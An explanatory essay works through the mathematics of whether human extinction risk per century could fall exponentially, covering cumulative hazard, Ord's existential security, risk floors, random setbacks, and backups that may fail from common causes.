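# Can the risk of human extinction fall exponentially? The argument and its assumptions

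## What would it mean for extinction risk to fall exponentially?

Human extinction means the end of the species with no successor. Researchers often state the risk as a probability per century. If that probability is the same every century, extinction is eventually certain, however small the probability is. But if each century carries, say, nine tenths of the risk of the century before, the risks add up to a modest total even over endless centuries, and humanity has a good chance of never dying out. This is the pattern people mean when they say that extinction risk could fall exponentially. The arithmetic is sound, but the claim is easy to get slightly wrong, and whether anything in the world would produce this pattern is a much harder question.

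### The terms

The risk per century is the probability that humanity goes extinct in a given century, provided it has survived to the start of that century. Suppose this risk stays at 1% forever. The chance of surviving one century is 99%, and the chance of surviving two is 0.99 × 0.99. Multiplying 100 such factors gives a 37% chance of surviving 100 centuries. The chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is about 1 in 23,000. The cumulative probability of extinction by a given date is 100% minus the survival probability, which is the chance that humanity survives to that date.

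In continuous time the counterpart of the risk per century is the hazard rate: the probability of extinction per unit of time, given survival so far. The concept comes from reliability theory, which nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers used to set their premiums. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards agency, compares the hazard rate to the reading on a car's speedometer. It holds for this instant, it may be different at the next, and units that have already failed no longer count. If the hazard rate is the speed, then the cumulative hazard is the distance covered, that is, the hazard rate added up over time, or the area under its curve. IEEE's *Hazard Function*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, gives the link to survival:

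S(t) = e^(−H(t))

where S is the survival probability and H the cumulative hazard. A constant 1% per century corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.01005 per century. After 100 centuries H is 1.005, and e^(−1.005) is the same 37%.

The long-run survival probability, the limit of S over time, is therefore positive only if the cumulative hazard stays below some finite bound. A hazard rate that falls towards zero may not be enough, because some rates keep falling while their cumulative total grows without bound.

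These ideas from engineering are awkward to apply to human extinction. In one of NIST's worked examples, about 30% of fuel pumps fail within five years, and a manufacturer can check that by counting pumps. There is only one humanity, so the probability of its extinction has to be a degree of belief, given the best evidence available. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) understands it this way in *Existential Risks*. He gives the example of the first atomic test, which some people feared beforehand would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody could yet be sure of that, so Bostrom counts it as a real risk at the time. On this reading, the risk per century can fall because people learn something, even if the danger itself doesn't change.

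The standard models also assume that every pump eventually fails, so the cumulative probability of failure rises to one. The hope behind an exponential decline in extinction risk is that humanity's cumulative probability of extinction will stay below one.

### What falls, and what only levels off

The cumulative probability of extinction cannot fall, exponentially or otherwise. Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that extinction is permanent, so the chance that it has happened by a given date can only rise or stay the same as the date moves later. At best, the cumulative probability levels off below one.

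What can fall exponentially is the risk per century, and with it the remaining risk: the chance that extinction happens at any time after a given date, for a humanity that has survived until then. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a numerical example in *The Precipice* (2020). The risk is 1% in the first century, 0.9% in the second, 0.81% in the third, and so on, always a tenth less than before. The chance of surviving every century is then about 90.46%. Worked out at intervals, with a constant 1% for comparison, Ord's schedule looks like this:

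| Centuries elapsed | Risk in the next century | Cumulative probability of extinction | Remaining risk | Cumulative probability at a constant 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.35% | 6.3% | 3.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 18.2% |
| 50 | 0.005% | 9.5% | 0.05% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 0.00003% | 9.5% | 0.0003% | 63.4% |

If the risk falls on this schedule, the total risk of extinction over an endless future is about the same as the risk over the first ten centuries at a constant 1% per century. At the constant rate, the risk of eventual extinction stays at 100%, however long humanity has already lasted.

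A risk that falls by the same proportion each period declines geometrically or, in continuous time, exponentially. If the hazard rate falls exponentially, the probability of survival levels off above zero. The term causes some confusion because writers on survival also speak of an "exponential survival curve", which means that the hazard rate is constant and the survival probability falls exponentially towards zero.

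People argued over this distinction during the Cold War, but about nuclear war rather than extinction. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade a mathematical certainty. In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*, Martin Hellman (1985) tried to prove that nuclear war was inevitable, but he set no deadline. Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, treated global war as a state that the world can enter but never leave, and compared deterrence to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers and a spin before each pull, the chance of death is 17% on the first pull, 67% within six pulls and 97% within twenty. Hellman held that war is eventually certain at any probability above zero, even one that varies with time.

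The last step is wrong. Suppose a revolver has one bullet and six chambers on the first pull, twelve on the second, twenty-four on the third, and so on, doubling every time. Every pull is dangerous, but the player has a 70% chance of never dying. Hellman's conclusion holds if there is a risk floor, a part of the risk that does not fall however much the rest does. Hellman may well have believed that any world relying on deterrence has such a floor, but that is a claim about deterrence and does not follow from the mathematics.

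*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) formalises the correction in a model with a starting probability of war and a yearly reduction factor. If the factor is constant, the eventual probability of war stays below one, whatever the starting point. If there is no reduction, or if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate, it goes to one. Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, gave a numerical example, which the political scientist Joseph Nye repeats in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). If the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year and each year's figure is 80% of the last, the total for all time is 5%. Such a steady decline is a demanding assumption, because after thirty years the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 80,000. Separately, Nye objects to the coin-flipping picture because one year's events alter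 the next year's odds. On this view, war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so likely in 1962.

### Existential security

Ord calls the goal existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Reaching it means lowering the risk and then continuing to lower it, because even a small constant risk adds up. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is about 5% of the time it has already survived. The risk need not reach zero, which Ord thinks is impossible and perhaps harmful to attempt. Ord describes this as living within a risk budget for the whole of the future. The budget is fixed and can't be replenished, so whatever one century uses is unavailable to the rest.

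Ord doubts that each generation would have to try harder than the one before for extinction risk to fall exponentially, because some work done now protects many later centuries at once. Examples include understanding the dangers better, building lasting institutions, and making civilisation more patient and prudent. A constant effort might then yield a shrinking risk. There may also be only a limited number of dangerous inventions to make. Ord presents these as possibilities, and the case for an exponential decline depends heavily on whether they, or something like them, are real.

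The risk can rise occasionally as long as the trend is down, and it only has to keep falling until some external limit, such as the death of the last stars. If that limit were a trillion years away, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1%. It therefore wouldn't matter in practice if the risk stopped falling at that level, though it is hard to see how anyone could establish that it had levelled off there and not at a level a thousand times higher.

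Existential risk is a wider category than extinction risk. Bostrom's definition covers any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Ord includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and what he described to the interviewer Andy Fitch as a world in chains, where a totalitarian regime rules the planet and cannot be dislodged. The arithmetic is the same for both categories because both concern events that cannot be undone, and Ord's numerical example starts with the chance of extinction and ends with the chance of existential catastrophe. However, a global tyranny that lasted for millions of years might be effective at preventing extinction, so the risk of extinction could fall in a world that had already suffered an existential catastrophe.

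The difference matters when reading published estimates. Ord's best-known figure, one in six for the next 100 years (as reported in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), covers every kind of existential catastrophe, so the risk of extinction alone must be smaller. That figure dates from 2020. In an update, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk of nuclear war had risen.

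### The time of perils

People who give a figure like one in six usually think the present is exceptional, and don't expect the same risk every century. Carl Sagan (1994) observed in *Pale Blue Dot* that the same technology first lets a species destroy itself and travel to other planets, and that both abilities arrive within a few centuries of a planet's multi-billion-year history. Sagan supposed that some civilisations learn to set limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The "time of perils" is now a name for the hypothesis that extinction risk is unusually high and will drop to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Ord's precipice is much the same idea, and it begins with the invention of the atomic bomb, when the risks people posed to themselves overtook the natural ones.

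Bostrom lists reasons why someone might expect the drop, without claiming to have established any of them. A superintelligence would be dangerous to create, but once created it might guide civilisation with far better foresight. Self-sustaining colonies might spread over several planets and solar systems. Or most of the revolutionary technologies might arrive within a few hundred years, and any that were going to cause a disaster would have done so by then.

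A time of perils and an exponential decline are different hypotheses, although they often appear together. If the risk fell from one in six per century to one in a million and stayed there, the perils would be over in any ordinary sense and humanity could expect to last about 100 million years, but it would still die out eventually. An exponential decline could happen without a dramatic shift from danger to safety, starting from 1% and proceeding too gradually for any generation to notice. The value of reducing risk today depends heavily on how low the risk goes after the perils, and how soon, and the philosopher David Thorstad has used this point to challenge the usual case for doing so.

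### State risks, transition risks and the survival curve

Whether the risk falls also depends on how it arises. A state risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in a dangerous condition. Asteroids are the standard example. Without any means of deflecting them, a large impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, also called a step risk, comes from passing through a change, and its size does not depend in any general way on how long the change takes. The reference entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and gives the introduction of advanced AI as perhaps the clearest case of a transition.

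The entry then infers that transitions make up most of the total risk, on the grounds that natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be transition risks, and human-made risks are the much larger group. This seems too quick, since nuclear arsenals are human-made and are dangerous for every year that they exist. The share of risk that comes from transitions affects whether total risk will decline. State risks last until somebody removes them, while a transition risk ends once humanity has come through the transition. If transitions make up most of the danger and there are a limited number of them, the risk per century will fall without anyone having to reduce it.

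Anders Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, plots state risks and transition risks on one graph. Sandberg decided that nobody knows enough to fill in a mortality table for humanity, but found the shape of the survival curve informative anyway. On a logarithmic scale, the survival probability under a constant state risk is a straight line sloping down, steeper for a higher hazard rate. A transition risk is a sudden vertical drop. Sandberg concludes that humanity should reduce state risks as early as possible, because flattening the line early helps more than flattening it by the same amount later. A transition that leaves the state risks unchanged can wait, perhaps indefinitely, but one that lowers them should come sooner, unless hurrying makes it more dangerous.

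A made-up example shows how much the last of these can matter. Suppose the state risk stays at 1% per century unless humanity goes through a transition with a 10% chance of killing everyone, after which the risk follows Ord's falling schedule. Refusing the transition means certain extinction in the long run, while accepting it gives an 81% chance of lasting survival. Yet for the first nineteen centuries, humanity is more likely to have survived if it refused, so anyone judging by the next few hundred years would call the transition a mistake.

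Other species' extinction rates give little reason to expect humanity's to fall. Sandberg cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen's finding that, within a family of organisms, the extinction rate stays roughly constant however long a species has lasted. Some fossil data depart from this slightly, and in different directions. In one study of foraminifera, a group of single-celled sea creatures, the rate rose with age, from 0.08 per million years for young species to 0.17 for species 40 million years old, while there are hints of a slight decline in data on marine plankton. Sandberg concludes that natural species survival is roughly exponential, meaning that the hazard is about constant. For humanity's hazard to fall towards zero, there would have to be reasons that don't apply to other species.

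Sandberg's note contains a model in which extinction risk can fall exponentially. Disasters of random size strike a population, and any disaster larger than the population wipes it out. If the population stays the same size, the hazard is constant, whatever the distribution of disaster sizes. If the population grows exponentially between disasters, some runs of the model end early, but in many others growth outpaces the disasters and the hazard falls exponentially. The population then has a positive probability of surviving indefinitely, and Sandberg concludes more generally that indefinite survival is possible if the hazard decreases fast enough. The growth can be in the number of people or in the number of independent groups. Sandberg adds that the analysis may fail if disasters grow along with the population, or if they strike different places at the same time.

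## How fast must the risk fall for long-run survival to be possible?

"Fast enough" has an exact meaning here, and it comes down to a sum. Number the centuries from now, and write r₁ for the risk in the first century, r₂ for the risk in the second, and so on. The chance of surviving all of them is an infinite product:

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

If no century has a risk of 100%, this product is above zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

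For any risk r, 1 − r is at most e^(−r), so the chance of surviving N centuries is at most e to the minus the sum of the first N risks. If that sum grows without bound, the chance of survival goes to zero. If the sum is finite, there is some century after which all the later risks add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several disasters happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so a humanity that reaches that century has a better than even chance of lasting forever. The chance of reaching it is above zero, because only a finite number of centuries come first and humanity might survive each of them, so the overall chance of lasting forever is above zero too.

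Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) present an economic model of technology and catastrophe in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They conclude from the continuous-time version of this condition that survival is possible only if, roughly, the world eventually keeps getting safer.

Even if the risk falls towards zero, long-run survival can be impossible if it falls too slowly. Suppose the risk is 1/6 in the first century, 1/7 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving N centuries is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × … × (N + 4)/(N + 5), which cancels to 5/(N + 5). This is 1 in 3 after ten centuries and 1 in 21 after a hundred, and it approaches zero as N grows.

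Meeting the condition also doesn't make long-run survival likely. Ten centuries at 50% risk followed by perfect safety would meet it, but the probability of long-run survival would be only about 0.1%. Other schedules fail the condition yet leave a high chance of survival for a very long time. Suppose the risk is 1% in centuries 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and zero in between. Extinction is eventually certain because there are infinitely many risky centuries. But only eight of them fall in the first billion years, so the chance of surviving that long is 92%, and it would take about 10^68 centuries for the chance to drop to a half.

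Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that when the cumulative hazard is finite, the expected lifetime is infinite and so is no longer a useful measure. The chance of lasting forever takes its place, and this chance rises the longer something has already survived.

### Survivable sequences

The neatest way to work with an exponential decline comes from Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, which asks what it would take for anything at all to last forever, whether a species, a civilisation or the data on a hard drive. Eubanks calls a sequence of yearly survival probabilities "survivable" if their infinite product is above zero. In the main example, the probability of surviving period n, for a subject that has reached it, is

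p^(b^(n−1))

where p is the probability of surviving the first period and b is a number between zero and one. To multiply these probabilities together, one adds the exponents: 1 + b + b² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − b). The long-run survival probability is therefore

p^(1/(1−b))

Eubanks calls 1/(1 − b) the "years at risk". If b is 0.6, this is 2.5, so an endless future carries the same total risk as 2.5 years at the first year's level.

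In this family, the hazard in each period is b times the hazard in the period before, so it declines exponentially in the strict sense. In Ord's schedule from *The Precipice*, the risk itself falls by a tenth each century. But at 1% the risk and the hazard are nearly equal, so Eubanks's formula gives a long-run survival probability of 90.44%, compared with 90.46% for Ord's schedule.

The formula also gives the risk that remains after n periods, because the survivors then face the same kind of sequence with every exponent multiplied by b^n. Once the total hazard still to come is small, the remaining risk is close to that hazard, so it shrinks in proportion to b^n. If the first century's risk is 1/6 and the hazard halves every century, the remaining risk after ten centuries is about 0.04%. If the hazard falls by only 1% a century, the remaining risk still shrinks toward zero eventually, but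 it stays above 10% for the first 51,000 years.

### Seven schedules with the same first century

The table below gives the chance of surviving to various dates if the risk in the first century is one in six. That is Ord's figure for all existential catastrophes, used here for convenience. The hazard in century n is the first century's hazard multiplied by the factor shown.

| Hazard in century n, relative to the first | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years | Forever |
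|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 16% | 1 in 83 million | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |
| Falls 1% each century | 17% | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 83 million |
| Falls 10% each century | 30% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Halves each century | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 1/n | 59% | 39% | 17% | 5% | 0 |
| 1/n^1.1 | 61% | 46% | 30% | 21% | 15% |
| 1/n² | 75% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |

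The risk in the second row falls exponentially, but so slowly that the decline barely improves the chance of long-run survival. At a 1% fall per century, 1/(1 − b) is 100, so humanity faces the equivalent of a hundred centuries with a one-in-six risk in each. The chance of survival is therefore 1 in 83 million, the same as in the top row under 10,000 years.

The 1/n schedule fails the test for long-run survival, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. Yet it gives humanity about a 5% chance of surviving a billion years, roughly four million times the chance under the 1% decline. It does better because its hazard falls quickly at the start, when the hazard is largest. It is down by half in the second century and by nine tenths in the tenth. The 1% decline produces the lower hazard after about 64,000 years, but by then humanity on that schedule has only about a 1 in 80 million chance of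 still existing. Anyone who cares only about the limit should still prefer the 1% decline, because its chance of survival levels off at about 1 in 83 million, while the chance under the 1/n schedule falls to zero. The 1% decline gives the better chance of survival only after about 10^45 years, long after the last stars have died.

The 1/n schedule gives a higher chance of surviving to any date in the first 1.2 million years than a 10% decline per century does, and a lower chance of surviving to any date after that. The 1/n² schedule, which is not exponential either, gives a higher chance of survival than even a halving of the risk every century.

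Long-run survival does not require an exponential decline in risk, and a slow exponential decline helps little. Survival depends on the cumulative hazard over the period of interest, and if the starting risk is high, most of that hazard can come early. One advantage of an exponential decline is that the total remaining risk becomes tiny sooner. After 100 centuries of halving it is about 1 in 10^31, while on the 1/n² schedule it is still about 0.2%.

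These results are very sensitive to the starting figure. Ord says that each estimate in *The Precipice* could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds that margin surprisingly narrow for such a topic. If the first-century risk is 1/18, the chance of lasting forever is 56% with a 10% decline and 89% with halving. If the first-century risk is 1/2, those chances fall to 0.1% and 25%.

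### On either side of 1/n

A risk that falls as 1/n lies on the boundary between a finite and an infinite total risk. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) consider a risk that falls as t^(−a). If a is above 1, the total is bounded and indefinite survival is possible without making any copies. If a is exactly 1, the total is unbounded. Eubanks has the same result for a hazard that falls as 1/n^(1+e), where e is any positive number. But the total hazard is at least 1/e, so the probability of long-run survival is very low when e is small.

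With e = 0.01 and a first-century risk of one in six, the long-run survival probability is above zero, but only about 1 in 92 million. The chance of surviving a billion years is 6.0%, compared with 4.8% under plain 1/n. For practical purposes the two schedules are almost the same, although only plain 1/n makes extinction certain in the long run.

Two hazards that both start at one in six and eventually fall in proportion to 1/n can still give very different chances of long-run survival. If the hazard is c/n, the chance of surviving N centuries falls roughly as N^(−c). In the table, c is 0.18, so each doubling of the period reduces the chance of survival by about 12%. In the earlier example of 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, the hazard approaches 1/n, so c is in effect 1 and each doubling halves the chance. The chance of surviving a billion years is then 1 in 2 million.

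Moving the exponent further from 1 does make a practical difference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^k while independent safety measures multiply it by (1 + t)^(−2). The total hazard over all time is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is above 1, so faster technological growth can reduce the long-run chance of survival to zero. If the hazard starts at 0.18 per century, raising k from 0.9 to 1.1 reduces the chance of surviving a billion years from 23% to about 1 in 1,500. Whether a real hazard would follow any of these curves depends on things like how much a richer society spends on safety.

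### Floors

Any risk floor makes the sum infinite, but its practical effect depends on its size and the length of time in question. A floor of one in a million per century lowers the chance of survival by about 1% over a million years. A billion years contain ten million centuries, so over that time the floor alone adds 10 to the cumulative hazard and cuts the chance of survival to about 1 in 22,000. If the risk above the floor starts at one in six and halves every century, the combined chance of survival is about 1 in 32,000.

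Modellers can easily assume a minimum risk that makes long-run survival very unlikely without noticing. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum looked at a model of the time of perils whose code set the risk after the perils at 0.0001 per period. If a period is a year, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10^(−43). Another reader, commenting on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, similarly objected that constant risk after the perils caps the value of preventing extinction now, and that it is an odd assumption if the population is growing, since 10^20 people should be harder to wipe out than 10^10.

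Natural disasters may set a floor below which the risk of extinction can't fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year, and then leave natural risk out of their model. A civilisation that "survives" in their sense avoids every human-made catastrophe and is destroyed by a natural one instead. If the natural risk were at that upper limit and nobody ever reduced it, humanity would have a 32% chance of lasting a million years and about a 1 in 98,000 chance of lasting ten million. But the true risk could be far lower, and some of it, such as the risk from asteroids, might be preventable.

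Nobody knows how high the floor is, and this uncertainty improves the odds. Ord works out the average chance of survival when the hazard is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum K. Over a time t the average is

(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

If K is one in a million per century, the formula gives a 10% chance of surviving a billion years. A floor fixed at the middle of the range, half of one in a million, would give 0.7%. The average is higher because the chance of surviving so long comes almost entirely from the cases where the floor is very low. The same effect is familiar from economics. When interest rates are uncertain, the paths with the lowest rates dominate the average value today of a distant payment (Perelló, Montero and colleagues, 2019, *Statistical analysis and stochastic interest rate modelling for valuing the future*).

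Ord notes, however, that if the hazard is certain to stay above some positive floor, this effect fades with time and the survival curve eventually drops exponentially. The chance of lasting forever cannot exceed the probability that there is no such floor. Someone who is 95% sure that there is a floor must therefore put the probability of long-run survival at 5% or less, whatever they think about the rest of the curve.

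### Several dangers at once

The hazard rates of separate dangers add up, so the total hazard over all time is finite only if each danger's total is finite. If the rates fall at different speeds, the one that falls most slowly eventually accounts for almost all of the remaining risk, even if it looked trivial at the start.

For example, suppose one danger carries a 10% risk in the first century and its hazard halves every century. A second danger carries a 0.1% risk in the first century, but its hazard falls by only 1% a century. By the eighth century the second danger is larger than the first, and over all time it contributes about a third of the cumulative hazard. The probability of long-run survival is 73%, compared with 81% without the second danger.

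The combined hazard falls by nearly half in each of the first four centuries, so an observer would have trouble predicting that its decline will later slow to 1% a century. Extrapolating from those four centuries would put the remaining risk at about 1.4%. It is actually about 10%, because nearly all of it comes from the danger that has scarcely changed. A floor is the extreme case, in which that danger does not decline at all.

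### Setbacks

A real hazard would presumably rise in some centuries and fall in others. Suppose that each century multiplies it by either 0.4 or 2, with equal chance and regardless of what happened before. The average of the two factors is 1.2, so the expected hazard grows by 20% a century and after 100 centuries is 83 million times its starting value. In a typical history, though, the hazard falls. One century of each kind multiplies it by 0.8, so after fifty of each it is about 1/70,000 of its starting value. The expected value is so high only because of a few histories with far more doublings than usual.

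The hazard's long-run behaviour depends on the average logarithm of the factors, not the average of the factors themselves. Here the average logarithm is about −0.11, or a fall of 10.6% per century. By the law of large numbers, the hazard's long-run rate of decline approaches this figure with probability one. From some point on, the hazard therefore stays below a curve that falls by, say, 5% per century, which makes the total hazard finite. Mikosch, Rezapour and Wintenberger (2017), in *Heavy Tails for an Alternative Stochastic Perpetuity Model*, arrive at the same requirement, a negative average logarithm, for a stream of payments discounted by random factors.

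The margin is narrow. If a good century multiplied the hazard by 0.5 instead of 0.4, good and bad centuries would cancel out, the hazard would keep returning to around its starting level, and extinction would be certain. Perelló and colleagues give a continuous version for interest rates, and the same formula applies to a hazard rate. The formula averages e to the minus the accumulated rate, which for a hazard rate is the probability of survival. Even if the rate drifts upwards on average, this probability levels off above zero as long as the drift is less than half the square of the volatility. If the drift equals half the square of the volatility, the probability falls towards zero as 1/√t.

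Even a finite total hazard can be large, and its size depends heavily on the order of good and bad centuries. If the first century's risk is again one in six and good and bad centuries strictly alternate, the long-run survival probability is 28% when a good one comes first and 6% when a bad one does, although the hazard declines at the same rate in both cases. One history in 32 begins with five doublings of the hazard in a row, which leaves humanity about a 1 in 97,000 chance of surviving the first six centuries.

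Very large totals are not especially rare. Harry Kesten proved that random sums of this kind have a power-law tail, as *A note on the Kesten–Grincevičius–Goldie theorem* (2015) recounts. With the factors 0.4 and 2, the exponent is about 0.35, which means that among very large totals, one ten times as large is a little less than half as likely. The tail is this heavy because of the bad centuries, when the factor is 2. The same note cites Goldie and Grübel's result that if the factors never exceed 1, the probability of a large total falls at least exponentially.

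All of this assumes that a setback multiplies whatever hazard there is at the time. A setback that doubles the hazard would raise a risk of one in a billion to only two in a billion. But some setbacks might undo all the progress at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924, so that people have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again. If this happened enough times, they suggest, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable. Suppose the hazard starts at one in six and halves every century, but each century also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collapse that puts it back to the start. Each collapse brings about a 31% chance of extinction before the risk is low again, so the collapses act like a floor of about 3 in 10,000 per century, and humanity could expect to last a few hundred thousand years.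 To remove that floor, the collapses would have to become rarer quickly enough for their probabilities to have a finite sum.

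## Can backups and separate settlements drive the risk down if they may fail together?

Making copies is the simplest process that would shrink a risk by the same proportion every period. Suppose something exists in N copies, each copy perishes with probability m in any period, and the survivors replace the lost copies before the next period starts. The thing disappears only if all N copies perish in the same period. If their fates are independent, this has probability m^N. With m at 10%, each additional copy cuts the remaining risk by 90%. This result relies heavily on independence, an assumption that may be badly wrong for human settlements.

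### Adding copies

Eubanks gives the example of data stored on hard drives. The owner starts with one drive, adds another each year in a separate location, and rebuilds any drive that fails. Each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a year. The risk of losing everything is then 50% in the first year, 25% in the second and 12.5% in the third, and it keeps halving every year. The data has a 29% chance of lasting forever. Nearly all the danger comes early, so data that survives the first five years has a 97% chance of lasting forever. If the owner began with ten drives and then added one a year, the data would have a 99.8% chance of lasting forever.

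So the number of copies only has to grow linearly, by one per period, for the hazard to fall exponentially. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that even logarithmic growth over time is enough for indefinite survival, provided the base of the logarithm lies between 1 and 1/m. They note that some random accidents, such as a person's head quantum-tunnelling away from the body, lie beyond any finite precaution. A single body can therefore never be perfectly safe, but a growing set of backups might be.

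An example with m at 10% shows why the base must be less than 1/m. A logarithm with base 5 goes up by one each time the elapsed time grows fivefold, so suppose there are three copies for the first 4 periods, four for the next 20, five for the next 100, and so on. Each stage lasts five times as long as the one before, but the risk per period is a tenth as large, so the whole stage carries half as much risk. The stages contribute 0.4%, 0.2%, 0.1% and so on, for a total of 0.8% over all time. With base 20, each stage would last twenty times as long as the one before and carry twice the risk, so extinction would eventually be certain. With base 10, which is exactly 1/m, every stage would carry roughly the same risk, and extinction would again be certain.

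After a million periods, the base-5 schedule has required only 11 copies. A schedule that started with three and added one every period would need about a million by then, and would have raised the chance of lasting forever from 99.2% to 99.9%. However, the hazard on the base-5 schedule falls roughly as t^(−1.43), a power of time, rather than exponentially. After a million periods, the remaining risk is still about 1 in 40,000 on the base-5 schedule, but practically zero on the schedule that adds a copy every period. Adding copies at a steady rate is therefore necessary for the risk to fall exponentially over time, but not for a good chance of lasting forever.

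Even less copying is needed if each copy is already getting safer by itself. A single world on the 1/n schedule that starts at one in six is certain to go extinct eventually. Two independent worlds on that schedule, each able to restore the other, would have about a 95% chance of lasting forever, because the chance of losing both in the same century falls roughly as 1/n². Sandberg and Armstrong argue more generally that one backup is enough when the risk falls as 1/t.

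The upkeep is modest too. If a tenth of the copies perish each period, the survivors have to multiply by about 1.11 to make up the loss, and only slightly more to grow with the logarithm of time. (Sandberg and Armstrong's formula gives a replacement rate of 1/m, which would be tenfold here. That looks like a slip, since it would be right only if m were the fraction that survives.)

Each copy needs some mass and energy, and nothing travels faster than light, so the number of copies can grow at most with the cube of time. Sandberg and Armstrong add that the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually put the remaining galaxies out of reach and stop this growth. The risk per period, m^N, then can't fall any further, which makes extinction eventually certain. But with m at 10%, fifty independent copies would put this floor at 1 in 10^50 per period, which is far too small to matter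 before the stars die. A more serious physical limit they raise is that matter that can store information may be unstable, which would destroy every copy.

The hard-drive example carries over poorly to people partly because replacing a drive takes hours, while replacing a settlement might take centuries. If two settlements each face a hazard of 0.1 per century, and a survivor needs ten years on average to re-establish the other, the pair will last about 51,500 years on average. If the survivor needs a thousand years, the pair will last about 2,000 years, only twice as long as one settlement alone.

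The other is that the drives can all be the same. Eubanks distinguishes between surviving by being many, as living things do under natural selection, and surviving by being smart, which is the only option for a single subject such as a civilisation. A single subject has to keep getting better at predicting its surroundings, because one fatal mistake ends it. Being many works best when the copies vary. Eubanks imagines an environment that rewards activity on every odd-numbered turn until turn 999, when it kills everything active. If all the copies have learned the same rule, they die together, however many there are. A varied population probably includes a few that happen to be inactive on that turn.

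### When copies fail together

Some dependence between copies is tolerable. Sandberg and Armstrong describe a population in which a certain fraction of the copies always share the same fate, while the rest are independent. The copies that share a fate count as one, so if they make up 90% of the population, it takes 90 copies to match ten independent ones. This requires many more copies, but logarithmic growth is still enough. Even if matching N independent copies took N² real ones, the number of copies would only have to grow as the square of a logarithm.

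Adding copies cannot keep driving the risk down if some danger threatens all of them at once and does not shrink as their number grows. Eubanks calls independence "a strong assumption" and gives the example of a giant comet. A constant yearly chance of a comet that kills the whole population would set a floor on the risk, however many copies there were. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such common-mode risks to dominate in practice.

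Suppose that in each period a shared cause destroys everything with probability c. Otherwise, the copies perish independently as before. The total risk per period is

c + (1 − c) × m^N

With m at 10%, this gives the following risks per period:

| Copies | No shared cause | c = 1 in 100,000 | c = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
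| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 500 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last column, the second copy reduces the risk a great deal, and the third still helps. Going from three copies to ten reduces the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, and further copies cannot reduce it below that. If the periods are centuries, a civilisation with a thousand such copies has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. Adding copies does not lower c, but c has to fall for the total risk to keep falling, and its values across all periods must have a finite sum for long-run survival.

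A civilisation adding copies could easily miss this, because its risk would fall by almost nine tenths with the second copy and about four fifths with the third. That looks like an exponential decline until the shared cause makes up most of the remaining risk.

Sandberg and Armstrong propose several independent management systems to deal with shared causes that arise within the backup system, such as a fault in the process that notices a missing copy or replaces it. These systems are themselves copies that can fail, so they need managing in turn, and the arrangement slowly grows into a tree. Sandberg and Armstrong offer no remedy for shared causes from outside, and they say that once the risk from these exceeds the tiny chance of losing all the copies to separate accidents, expanding the scheme has no advantage.

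Engineers have had to put numbers on this problem, because nuclear plants and chemical works rely on duplicate pumps, valves and sensors. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides from a Norwegian university, describes the most common method, the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failure rate into a part with independent causes and a part with causes that disable all the components together. Beta is the second part as a fraction of the whole. In other words, it is the probability that a failure, once it has happened, is a shared one. If a single component fails with probability m, the chance of losing all N is roughly

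βm + ((1 − β)m)^N

The risk never drops below β times the risk with one component, however large N becomes. If β is 5%, redundancy can reduce the risk by at most a factor of twenty.

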